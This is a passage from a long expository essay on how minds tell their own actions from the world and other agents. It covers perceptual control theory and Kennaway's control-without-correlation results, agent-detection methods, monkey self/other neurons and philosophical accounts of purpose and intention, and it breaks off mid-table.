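Hunger and thirst belong to larger mechanisms that keep quantities such as blood sugar near a safe level. When blood sugar falls too low, the body turns stored glycogen into glucose, and it stops as the level recovers. This is *negative feedback*, in which a departure from some value causes a change that reduces the departure. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes how William Powers, an engineer who had worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, applied the idea to behaviour. Someone who finds the light too bright may turn their head, walk into the shade or put on sunglasses, which are very different movements that all make things look less bright.

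According to Powers's *perceptual control theory*, organisms act to keep what they perceive at reference values. Powers (1973) called behaviour "the control of perception". If that is right, a mind might recognise its own influence in the sensations that stay where it wants them. But these are also the sensations that a search for correlations is most likely to miss.

### The loop

Let p be a perception, r its reference value and o the system's output. Let d be the disturbance, which is everything else that affects p. In the simplest loop,

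p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

The *gain*, G, is the amount of output that the system produces for each unit of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

With G = 100, r = 10 and d = 5, p is 1005/101, or about 9.95. Since p = o + d, the output is about 4.95. Other disturbances give these values:

| Disturbance d | Output o | Perception p |
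|---|---|---|
| −20 | 29.70 | 9.70 |
| 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 9.95 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 9.98 |

The disturbance ranges over 28 units and the perception over less than 0.3. The loop keeps the perception this steady without measuring the disturbance, d. Kennaway (2013) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation* that a thermostat cannot distinguish a candle beside it from a crowd of people or warm weather, because it senses only its own temperature and its setting.

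Unlike the comparator in the reafference principle, which compares feedback with a prediction, this loop compares it with a target value, so it needs no forward model. But its output must move the feedback toward the target. If the sign is wrong, every correction enlarges the error, as Mittelstaedt suggested for the fly with the twisted head.

The equations treat everything as happening at once. If we instead calculate the perception and the output in turn, starting with no output and d = 5, the error is 5 and the output jumps to 500. The perception is then 505, so the next output is −49,500. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed that these growing swings disappear if the output moves only part of the way towards each newly calculated value. The best fraction is 1/(1 + G), here 1/101, which brings the output to 4.95 in a single step. At twice that fraction,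 the output swings back and forth forever. Real muscles also take time to build up force, so living control systems have some of this slowing built in.

### Control without correlation

To find your own dot among several, you can look for the one whose movements match your pushes. Good control destroys this match. Kennaway demonstrated this with an *integrating controller*, whose output keeps changing for as long as there is an error:

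do/dt = k(r − p)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the output changes. A person behaves roughly like this when they keep pushing a mouse until a drifting cursor is back in place, and then hold it there. Kennaway set k to 100 and r to zero, let the disturbance vary randomly on a timescale of about a second, and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds.

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
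| Output and perception | 0.002 |
| Output and disturbance | −0.999 |
| Perception and disturbance | 0.043 |

In runs of this length, Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the output has no detectable correlation with the perception that drives it, yet it is an almost perfect mirror image of the disturbance, which the controller cannot sense.

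When r is zero, do/dt = −kp, so the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. Kennaway proves that a quantity that varies and ends where it started has no correlation with its own rate of change, so if the output does this, it has no correlation with the perception. The tide, for example, passes each height once on the way up and once on the way down, so knowing that the water is high doesn't tell you whether it is rising. Adding up o × do/dt over a run gives the final value of o²/2 minus its initial value, which is zero if the output ends where it started. Even if it doesn't, the correlation shrinks towards zero over a long run in which the output stays within bounds.

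In the proportional loop of the first table, by contrast, output is a straight-line function of perception, o = 100(10 − p), so with a fixed reference value and no noise their correlation is exactly −1. But p moves very little. If the disturbance typically varies by 1, p varies by about 0.01. If another part of the mind reads p separately, with a random error of 0.1, it will find a correlation of only about −0.1, so in practice a little noise can hide the connection in this loop too.

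Knowing most of the disturbances doesn't help much in predicting the perception either. In Kennaway's simulation, output and disturbance always add up exactly to the perception. With a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the sum of the output and the measured disturbances correlated at only 0.13 with the perception. A mind in this position would predict the perception badly while controlling it well.

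People produce the same pattern. In an online demonstration, Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, asks visitors to keep a cursor under a target while an invisible disturbance pushes it about. The correlation between cursor and mouse is usually between −0.2 and 0.2, while the correlation between mouse and disturbance is usually stronger than −0.99. Marken (2014), in *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, repeats the same disturbance halfway through a one-minute run. People make almost the same hand movements in both halves, with a correlation of about 0.99, although the small cursor movements they see in each half are typically unrelated. Anyone who tries this with their eyes closed soon loses the cursor, so people aren't replaying the movements from memory. Anyone with a mouse can check these values, which are typical of the demonstrations and don't come from a stated sample.

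An experiment by Powers comes closer to the problem of telling oneself from others. Four cursors moved up and down side by side, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle affected all four equally, moving two up when it moved the other two down. The subject picked one cursor and held it steady. The handle's correlation with that cursor was normally below 0.1, while its correlation with the others ranged from 0 to 0.8. A mind that chose the cursor most correlated with its commands would therefore tend to pick one it was not trying to control.

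The choice would be partly right, since the handle did move all four cursors. But correlation can reveal side effects of the hand's movements and still miss the effect the person intended.

### Changing the reference value

The subject can reveal the controlled cursor by deciding to hold it somewhere else. All four cursors shift when the handle moves, but only the controlled one goes to the chosen place and stays there. Letting go of the handle also reveals it, because the controlled cursor then starts to wander like the others.

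Kennaway simulated the first method by varying the reference value r at random, independently of the disturbance. The correlation between output and perception rose from zero to 0.72, and the correlation between r and perception was 0.998. The correlation with r is the better guide, because output and perception can remain uncorrelated even when r varies. This happened in another of Kennaway's loops, where the output sets how fast the perception changes, as the opening of a tap sets how fast a bath fills. The correlation between output and perception there was −0.04, while the correlation between r and perception was 0.997.

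A mind that wants to find what it controls should therefore compare its sensations with its reference values, the values it wants them to have, as well as with its motor commands. It can do this better than an onlooker, who cannot observe the reference values. It should choose some of these values by a coin toss, as with the pushes of a mouse, in case it has come to want whatever was already happening.

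### The test for the controlled variable

An onlooker can find out what somebody is controlling, but often not just by watching. Willett and colleagues told some viewers of their rubber-band video to watch the knot, whose position was being controlled. Only five of these 40 viewers worked out the goal, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the pen.

Powers's alternative was to disturb things and see what resists. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, explains the *test for the controlled variable* with an imaginary soldier standing at attention. The experimenter guesses that the soldier is controlling the angle of one arm, and calculates that a sideways force of one kilogram would raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees. When the experimenter applies that force, the arm moves only one degree, so something must be opposing the force.

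If the arm had moved by nearly 30 degrees, the experimenter would have had to drop the guess and try another variable. If several related guesses pass, the best one is the variable with the smallest ratio of observed to predicted change. The experimenter also has to look for whatever opposes the disturbance, in this case the arm muscles. Kennaway mentions that a nail can also hold an object in place against a force, but a nail draws on no source of energy. Finally, the experimenter should block the subject's view or feeling of the variable, because nobody can control what they cannot sense. In the experiment with four cursors, covering the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference.

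The disturbance must be weak and slow enough for the person to counter. An experimenter who wrenches the soldier's arm upwards can't tell whether the soldier was trying to hold it steady, because the arm would move either way.

The same test can uncover controlled variables that are less obvious than a position. Suppose the soldier has orders to point at a helicopter. The arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. When the helicopter moves, the arm follows, and the angle between the arm and the soldier's line of sight to the helicopter stays near zero. Powers infers that one loop controls this angle by changing the reference value of another loop, which controls the arm. When Powers asked subjects to hold constant something other than a single cursor's position, most were baffled at first, but most eventually found possibilities such as keeping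 two cursors level or three in a straight line.

In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, Marken automated a version of the test. A mouse moves three cartoon characters at once, and the player uses one of them to dodge a stream of doughnuts. The program applies a different disturbance to each character and calculates how closely each follows its own disturbance. The character that follows its disturbance least is the one the player is moving on purpose. A person watching the screen cannot tell which character that is, but the program can identify it because it also has a record of the disturbances.

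A mind could run the test on itself without an experimenter, because gusts of wind and bumps in the road supply the disturbances. But it would have to know how far a sensation would have moved if it had done nothing. For that, it would need either a model of the world or a willingness to stop controlling the sensation for a while.

### Criticisms of the theory

In 1960, the president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists dismissed control systems as a greatly oversimplified description of some restricted parts of human behaviour, and proposed replacing the word "model" with "analogy". Powers argued in reply that engineers had modelled control systems on people. In the 1930s, they built these systems to take over jobs that people had been doing, such as adjusting a meter reading to keep a liquid at the right acidity, so they first had to study what the people did. His account of the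 history is reasonable, but two systems can do the same job by different means.

The tracking results do not settle the matter either, as one of Powers's own experiments shows. He changed how the handle affected the cursor, so that the same movement had more effect near the edges of the screen than in the middle. Subjects compensated just as the equations predicted, and most noticed nothing. Powers called this a "behavioral illusion" because the relation between disturbance and response reflects how the handle works, though it appears to reflect how the person works. The same reasoning weakens Marken's finding that a control model's mouse movements typically correlate at 0.99 with those of the person doing the task, since any system that keeps the cursor on the target has to make nearly the same movements, however it works inside.

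Other critics say that feedback is too slow for rapid movements. Powers (2005), in a preface to a later edition of the 1973 book, calls this a myth. Kennaway's analysis suggests that feedback can cope with delay, but only by responding more slowly. If the output takes λ seconds to have an effect, the integrating controller is stable only when k is below about 1/λ, so a delay of a fifth of a second limits k to about 5. Such a loop has no effect on an error for the first fifth of a second, then needs about as long again to remove most of it. It can follow a drifting cursor but cannot correct a movement that is over in a tenth of a second, so something else, perhaps a forward model, has to get such movements right.

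Lindsay (1974), in *Book review / Behavior*, accepted that Powers's model differs in kind from a stimulus-response model, but objected that stimulus-response models were not as universal in psychology as Powers claimed. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, complained that behavioural scientists saw the words "input" and "output" in a diagram of a control system and mistook it for a stimulus-response device with a feedback loop added. But in the engineers' diagrams, the "input" is the reference value, which in an animal comes from inside.

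Mansell and Carey, who support the theory, argue that it applies to ordinary life as well as to holding a cursor still. They describe a model of how baseball fielders catch a high ball. The simulated fielder runs so as to control the sideways position of the ball's image on the retina and the speed at which the image moves, and it reaches the ball without predicting where it will land. They also describe rats and cockroaches that protect their food by keeping a minimum distance from thieves, using whatever movements this takes. These examples extend the theory beyond the laboratory screen, though they still concern positions and speeds. Whether such feedback counts as purpose is a separate dispute.

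### What the loop does not represent

A control loop keeps some of a mind's sensations near chosen values, but it does not identify which part of a sensation the mind itself caused. When p is 9.95, the system has contributed 4.95 and the world 5, but the loop acts only on the total. Similarly, a thermostat works without distinguishing the heat of its furnace from the heat of the sun.

A mind could tell the changes it causes in a sensation from outside changes by subtracting the effect of its own output, as in the reafference principle. For example, a cyclist who has to lean left to keep going straight can tell that the wind is blowing from the left. But this requires knowing what a given lean would do in still air, which is already a forward model.

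The loop also does not represent itself as the controller. The error r − p is the difference between the value a sensation should have and the value it has, and neither term refers to the controller. An additional mechanism could track which sensations follow their reference values and classify those as its own to control, but the loop works just as well without one. For example, a healthy person's blood sugar stays near its reference value all day, but hardly anyone feels that they are keeping it there.

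## Telling other agents from the rest of the world

A wrestler can work out how hard an opponent is pushing by subtracting the effects of their own movements, just as a cyclist can work out the wind. This is enough to tell self from world, but it doesn't show that the opponent is trying to win while the wind has no goal. Unpredictability doesn't distinguish them either, because gusts can be as hard to predict as an opponent.

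The opponent's behaviour over time offers better clues. If I shove my opponent, they shift their weight to stay upright, so their balance would pass Powers's test for the controlled variable. They also respond to what I do, though not perfectly, whereas the wind blows just as hard whether or not I lean into it. Watson thought that such imperfect contingency between action and response leads infants to social partners. Finally, a goal explains the opponent's movements. A step sideways, a grab at my arm and a drop to one knee seem unrelated until I assume my opponent wants to put me on my back.

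Things that are not agents can show each of these signs. A sapling springs back when I push it, and a shopping trolley with a bad wheel responds imperfectly to steering. I could explain a river's course by a desire to reach the sea, though gravity explains it better.

### What can move by itself

One simple approach is to look for things that start moving without a push. In *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback*, Demirel, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2021) looked for the least computation needed to sort a scene into self, other and passive objects. They simulated two robot arms facing each other, with a ball between them that could slide along a line. The analysis used the movements of seven points, three on each arm and one on the ball, so it did not have to find the arms in an image.

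The first step groups points whose velocities correlate over a long period. Across 50,000 random interactions, the points on each arm correlated with one another, which gave one group per arm. The second step labels the group that correlates with one arm's motor commands "self" and the remaining group "other". The ball did not correlate with either arm's commands overall, but it did while an arm was touching it.

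Demirel and colleagues argue that infants could make this distinction before they have a forward model. Someone playing a new video game can find their character by pressing buttons at random. If the game then swapped left and right, the player's predictions would be wrong, but they would still know which character was theirs. This agrees with Wen and Haggard's finding that people can identify a dot they control even when its movements are rotated. But the grouping works only if the two arms move independently, which the researchers ensured. Someone who promptly copied another person's movements would be grouped with that person.

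Correlation also can't show whether the arm moved the ball or the ball moved the arm, because it is the same in both directions. Demirel and colleagues therefore devised a measure called *acceleration transfer*. It compares the accelerations of two points at each moment and counts a transfer when one loses acceleration while the other gains it, as when a hand strikes a ball. In the resulting diagram, arrows led from the arms to the ball but none led away from it. They treat anything that only receives acceleration as passive.

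They then tested whether the measure could identify which arm had pushed the ball, and compared it with two standard measures of directed influence, *transfer entropy* and *Granger causality*. Both test whether one signal's past helps to predict another. The scores below penalise missed pushes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Movements of the two arms | Acceleration transfer | Transfer entropy | Granger causality |
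|---|---|---|---|
| One pushes steadily, the other is still | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| One pushes with varying force, the other is still | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Both move at random | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Acceleration transfer did best, but it produced more false alarms when the arm that wasn't pushing the ball was also speeding up and slowing down. Demirel and colleagues mention that billiards could also make their rule fail, since the white ball passes on movement it received from the player. A clockwork toy would cause a different problem, because it moves by itself but has no goals. Infants seem to check whether a thing controls its own actions as well as whether it moves by itself, according to evidence that Demirel and colleagues cite.

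### What would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter criterion. It counts a system as an agent if the system would adopt a different *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plumber's plug can. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber who knew about the wider pipe would fetch a bigger plug.

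Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the other side with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways: it goes right and the cheese is there, or it slips left and the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is therefore

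P(cheese | choose right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kenton and colleagues start with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, which gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Changing the ice, the cheese or both gives these results:

| p | q | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
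| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A real mouse will switch sides when it should, once it has had enough trials to learn about each change. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right gets the cheese just as often in the first row, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them there. Kenton and colleagues tell them apart by changing the ice or the cheese and checking whether the policy changes.

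The same method can reveal what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It still adjusts to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, even though nothing further depends on getting the cheese, so the cheese is the goal.

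This criterion and Powers's test disagree about thermostats. A thermostat counteracts an open window or a cold night, so it passes Powers's test. But if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Likewise, a game-playing program that no longer learns is generally not an agent by itself, but it is one when considered together with its training.

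Changing the ice under a mouse takes a laboratory, but a wrestler can run a small version of the experiment during a match. Guarding the left leg changes what an attack on that leg would achieve. If the opponent then goes for the right leg, they have adapted to the change, which the wind would not do.

The procedure has trouble with agents who share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a robot helps a human with a shared goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a serious problem for distinguishing self from other, because two people carrying a sofa would count as one agent when they cooperated well. Each person could still use their own motor commands to tell which hands were theirs.

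*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Kenton and colleagues, like others who model agents from outside, predict behaviour without explaining the mechanism that produces it. This is a fair objection to a theory of what agency is, but it matters less to a mind that only needs to know whether it is facing an agent.

### Where an agent ends

The procedure's answer also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the cheese, it identifies the mouse's position as the goal, as if the mouse liked the right-hand square. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every judgement about agency relies on similar choices about where the system's boundary lies, what makes the system the cause of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The thermostat, for example, is not an agent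 on its own, but it becomes part of one when the boundary includes its designers.

A *Markov blanket* is a statistical way to draw a boundary. It is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, such that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

If I were wrestling, the blanket would consist of what my senses receive and what my muscles do. My opponent's plans can affect my brain only through my senses, and my plans can affect my opponent only through my muscles. Someone with a complete record of these sensations and movements would learn nothing more about my plans by also reading my opponent's mind.

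Theorists disagree about whether such blankets are the real boundaries of living things or only features of the models people build of them. Either way, a blanket doesn't show that there is an agent inside it. A stone has a blanket too, because the weather warms or cools the inside of the stone only through its surface.

Yon and Corlett (2022) wrote *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket* in response to an article by Bruineberg and colleagues on the roles Markov blankets could play in the study of life and mind. They suggest that the mind of a person or an animal might itself contain something like a Markov blanket, as its model of where it ends and the world begins. This could be true even if blankets exist only in models, because the claim is about the model inside the animal's head. A stone has a blanket without representing it, and a person could represent their own boundary in the wrong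 place. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that people treat their senses and actions as the only routes between themselves and the world, not merely that they know where their skin ends.

### Neurons for self, other and both

A mind that has found another agent still has to work out what that agent is doing. According to Manneschi and colleagues, theories of how the self-other distinction develops typically start from the hypothesis that the brain uses its representations of itself to model others. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a similar method for detecting agents in the first place. An AI system trained on its own task checks whether variations in its dynamics can predict some part of its surroundings. If they can, the system treats that part as an agent. The system might overlook agents that behave very differently from itself.

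A brain that uses the same representations for itself and others has to keep track of whose action it is representing. *Mirror neurons* do not provide this information, because they fire similarly when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it.

Researchers could not have discovered this by studying one monkey alone. If a neuron fires when the monkey reaches for a button, they can't tell whether it would also fire when another monkey reaches. They would also miss any neuron that responds only to others. Oka and Isoda describe neurons in motor areas that start firing long before a monkey moves. Researchers took this early firing as a sign that the monkey was controlling its own action, but later experiments with a second individual showed that this is not always true.

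Yoshida, Saito and colleagues, in *Representation of others' action by neurons in monkey medial frontal cortex*, recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex while two monkeys monitored each other. Many of the neurons responded selectively to the partner's action. OIST's *Dr. Masaki Isoda identifies neural structure for self-other distinction in motor domain* reports that these neurons were more common in the superficial part of the region than in the deeper part.

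Ninomiya, Noritake and colleagues (2020), in *A causal role for frontal cortico-cortical coordination in social action monitoring*, compared two brain areas in the same task. A monkey and its partner, which was either another monkey or a human experimenter, took turns to choose among three buttons. If the choice was right, both received water. The right button changed without warning every 11 to 17 trials, so each could learn from the other's successes and mistakes. The neurons whose activity changed around the time of a choice fell into three groups:

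| Neurons that responded | Ventral premotor cortex | Medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| More to the monkey's own action | 92 (33%) | 47 (22%) |
| Similarly to both | 105 (38%) | 68 (32%) |
| More to the partner's action | 80 (29%) | 100 (47%) |

The neurons ranged from responding almost only to the monkey's own action to responding almost only to the partner's, so the groups are not sharply separate. Other brain areas have a different balance. In the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, 65% of action-related neurons responded only to the monkey's own action, 13% only to an experimenter's and 22% to both (*Pragmatic representations of self- and others’ action in the monkey putamen*).

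Ninomiya and colleagues also replaced the live partner with a film of a monkey or of a wooden stick making the choices. On average, the partner neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex responded most strongly to correct choices by a live partner, less strongly to those by a filmed monkey, and least strongly to those by the stick. This suggests that these neurons are sensitive to whether an animal is acting, though a live partner differs from a film in many other ways. When the researchers blocked the pathway from the premotor to the prefrontal area, the monkeys became worse at using their partner's actions, especially a live partner's, but not at using the results of their own actions.

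The setting can affect how researchers classify a neuron, even when two monkeys are present. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* describes an experiment in which two monkeys grabbed food from a table. When they sat facing each other and could not reach the same food, neurons in the parietal cortex responded mainly to the monkey's own movements. When they sat side by side and competed for food, the neurons responded to a combination of both monkeys' movements. Researchers who had tried only the first arrangement might have classified these as self neurons.

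These experiments show that the monkey brain keeps track of who is acting, but they don't show how it finds out. In Ninomiya and colleagues' task, the buttons lit up on the side of whoever was due to choose, so the monkeys could always see whose turn it was.

### Modelling how others see oneself

A wrestler can fool an opponent, but not the wind, by faking a move to the left, because only the opponent has expectations. *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) describes a series of selves in which other agents' expectations matter from the second level on.

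The *first-order self* lets an organism distinguish a change it caused from the same change when it merely observes it. Bennett and colleagues equate this with reafference. In their example, Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains, but forcing her into one will not make it rain. He has to distinguish Alice wearing a raincoat because of him from Alice wearing it for her usual reasons. Bennett and colleagues call whatever marks this difference a *causal identity*.

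Bob can also form causal identities for others. If Larry puts the coat on Alice, Bob needs a separate identity for Larry, based on what the changes Larry causes have in common. Bob can form one only if he can represent the difference between Larry's effects and other events, and he will do so only if that difference matters to his survival. A sailor could form a causal identity for the wind under the same conditions. Bennett and colleagues accept that something can have a causal identity without having intentions, so only some of the causes Bob identifies at this level are agents.

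The *second-order self* is one agent's model of how another agent models it. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has to send a yes or no to a listener who either takes signals literally or reverses them. Without evidence about the listener, the speaker succeeds at most half the time, but a speaker who can first send a test signal and watch the response can succeed every time. They call what the speaker learns from the test the smallest possible second-order self. But the same test works on a light switch that may be upside down, so the example shows only that the speaker must track how the listener responds. Faking a move to the left requires more, because I have to predict what my opponent will expect me to do next.

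The *third-order self* adds further layers: my prediction of your prediction of my prediction of your prediction of me. Bennett and colleagues connect it with trust over time. In their model, a promise cannot sustain trust if the person making it can still gain by breaking it, however well the two people understand each other. Trust becomes possible if the person making the promise can publicly accept a loss to give up the option of cheating. These results hold for idealised learners and players, so they show when such layers would be useful but don't establish which animals have them.

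## What intentions add to control

A wrestler who fakes a move to the left begins with the same step as one who means to go left. The wrestler knows from the start which it is, but the opponent may find out too late. Intentions therefore seem like a good way to tell one's own actions from everything else. But a feedback loop also seems to aim at something, since it drives a sensation towards a reference value. If that is enough for intentionality, in the philosopher's sense of being about something, it is less clear what intentions add to control.

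### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by defining it through behaviour. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because although people make clocks for a purpose, the hands aren't heading for any final position.

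Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because signals from the goal must at some point direct it. A homing torpedo receives such signals all the way to its target ship. A snake receives them only before it strikes, because the strike is too fast for its eyes to correct. They reserved the word "teleological", which traditionally refers to explanation by purposes, for behaviour that depends on the remaining error, meaning how far it still is from the goal. The torpedo turns because of its current error, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* still defends purpose in this way, and argues that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive.

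Rosenblueth and colleagues also observed that when we decide to drink, we choose to bring the glass to our mouth, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They suggested that this is why an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex cannot reproduce a voluntary act, since the stimulation triggers a movement without a purpose. The observation fits the torpedo less well, because we wouldn't say that a torpedo chooses to sink a ship. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that a torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one.

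Later philosophers tried to say more exactly which patterns of behaviour count as goal-directed. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes the two conditions that most of them used. *Plasticity* means that a system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence* means that it compensates for disturbances on the way. A hunting falcon meets both conditions.

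A pendulum comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts and however often someone pushes it, so reaching the same end state despite disturbances isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts the pendulum with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which clearly has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude similar cases, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. Okasha also questions whether goal-directedness is an objective property or something that people project onto nature.

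### Looking for something that does not exist

In 1918, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out that someone can hunt for a pin when there is none. This is a problem for the 1943 definition, because a pin that isn't there sends no signals and cannot stand in any relation to the person looking for it. The philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler used this problem to object to the feedback theory. An alchemist can spend a lifetime seeking the philosopher's stone, which does not exist, and the search is as purposeful as a torpedo's search for its target.

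Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, also objected to how Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour. They had counted any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object would be "behaving" if other objects moved around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper.

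Scheffler's example was a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat is presumably waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. Under a theory that defines goals by observed success, we cannot tell which animal the cat is waiting for, because it hasn't caught anything.

Tugby argues that the obvious repair, saying that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out, is hard to state without running into counterexamples or going in a circle, and that philosophers have had the same trouble with properties like fragility. A glass wrapped in foam is fragile although it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, a timid cat might be waiting for a mouse and yet run away when one appeared. We could add the condition that nothing interferes with the pursuit of the cat's goal, but that uses the notion of a goal to explain what a goal is.

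A better reply is that the goal is a state inside the system. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C on a freezing night, but the heater can only warm the room to 12°C. The error stays at 8 degrees, so the heater runs until morning. The setting exists all along and explains why the heater stays on, even though the room never reaches that temperature. In the same way, the cat's brain could hold a reference value for something like the sight of a mouse between its paws, whether or not there is a mouse in the wall.

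Rosenblueth and colleagues had made this reply difficult for themselves by defining purpose without regard to internal structure. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked this restriction and the word "teleological", and largely accepted the idea of feedback. So the missing pin is a good objection to the 1943 definition, but a weak one to the claim that purposes are reference values.

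### How much does a thermostat want?

It still isn't obvious what makes a dial setting *about* a temperature. This is a small instance of Brentano's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes as the problem of explaining how mental states can be about things. For example, to desire chocolate, I must somehow represent chocolate.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that we take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. He thought that if this works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the thing really has beliefs. The stance works in a modest way for a thermostat. We can predict that it will turn on the heating because it "wants" the room to be at 20°C and "believes" that the room is colder.

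Dennett thought a thermostat's beliefs were minimal. The same device could regulate something other than a room without any internal change, so its states are barely about rooms. If we gave it more ways to sense and heat rooms, fewer and fewer things could take the room's place. On this view, the thermostat differs from us only in degree, and there is no point at which aboutness begins.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, treats agency in the same way. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this leaves open why the stance works for a given system, and so whether it will go on working in new circumstances. jbkjr agreed that answering this requires further assumptions about the mechanism. The intentional stance also does little to tell me which agent I am. I can take it towards every wrestler in a gym, including the one in a film of last week's match who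 turns out to be me.

Even when we know the mechanism, it can be unclear what a state is about. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The movement probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. Their reference value could be about light, because that is what they sense, or about predators they may never meet, because avoiding them is probably why the plankton have it.

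I think a control loop has intentionality in a thin sense, because it contains a standard that the world can fail to meet. Its signal can also be misleading, as when a candle beside a thermostat keeps the heating off in a cold room. But the loop lacks a state that, like an intention, represents an action as something it is doing.

### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that people know their intentional actions *without observation*. If I am opening a window, I know that without watching my hands, but you have to look to find out. On this account, I don't first notice a movement and then search for evidence that it was mine.

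Anscombe illustrated what is special about this knowledge with a man who takes a shopping list round the shops while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. An intention is like the man's list because it sets a standard for the action. A thermostat's setting also sets a standard, while its temperature reading is more like the detective's list.

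People can be wrong about what they are doing. I may believe that I am opening the window when it is stuck. People can also succeed without knowing it. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, someone presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies at once. The writer may doubt that the last copy is legible, but if it is, the writer made it intentionally. It is therefore more plausible that people know without observation what they are trying to do than what they have achieved.

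John Searle distinguished a *prior intention*, which a person forms before acting, from an *intention in action*, which accompanies any voluntary act. Veillette (2025), in *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, gives the example of writing a sentence. The writer intends beforehand to express a thought but hasn't planned each word and keypress, which are still intentional.

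Searle added that an intention must cause what it represents. Suppose a man plans to kill his uncle. The thought upsets him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. The plan causes the death he intended, but he does not carry out the plan. Searle therefore required that an intention in action also cause the movement, and the driver had no intention in action to run anyone over.

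A match between what happens and what I intended is evidence that I acted, but it can mislead me. If I decide to drop to my left and my opponent throws me to the left at that instant, what happened matches what I intended, but I didn't do it. A comparator that checked feedback only against my goal would wrongly attribute the fall to me.

### Intentions at different levels

In 2008, Élisabeth Pacherie divided intentions into three levels. A *distal* intention represents the overall goal, and people often form it well in advance. A *proximal* intention starts and guides a particular action in the present situation. A *motor* intention specifies the movement in detail, mostly outside awareness.

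Imagine that Maria decides in the afternoon to have the porch lit when her guests arrive. That is her distal intention. When she hears a car, she intends to press the left-hand switch now, which is the proximal intention, and her motor system sets a path for her hand. Her action can succeed at some of these levels and fail at others:

| What happens | Motor intention | Proximal intention | Distal intention |
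|---|---|---|---|
| She presses the left switch and the light comes on | Match | Match | Match |
| She presses the left switch, but the bulb is dead | Match | Match | Failure |
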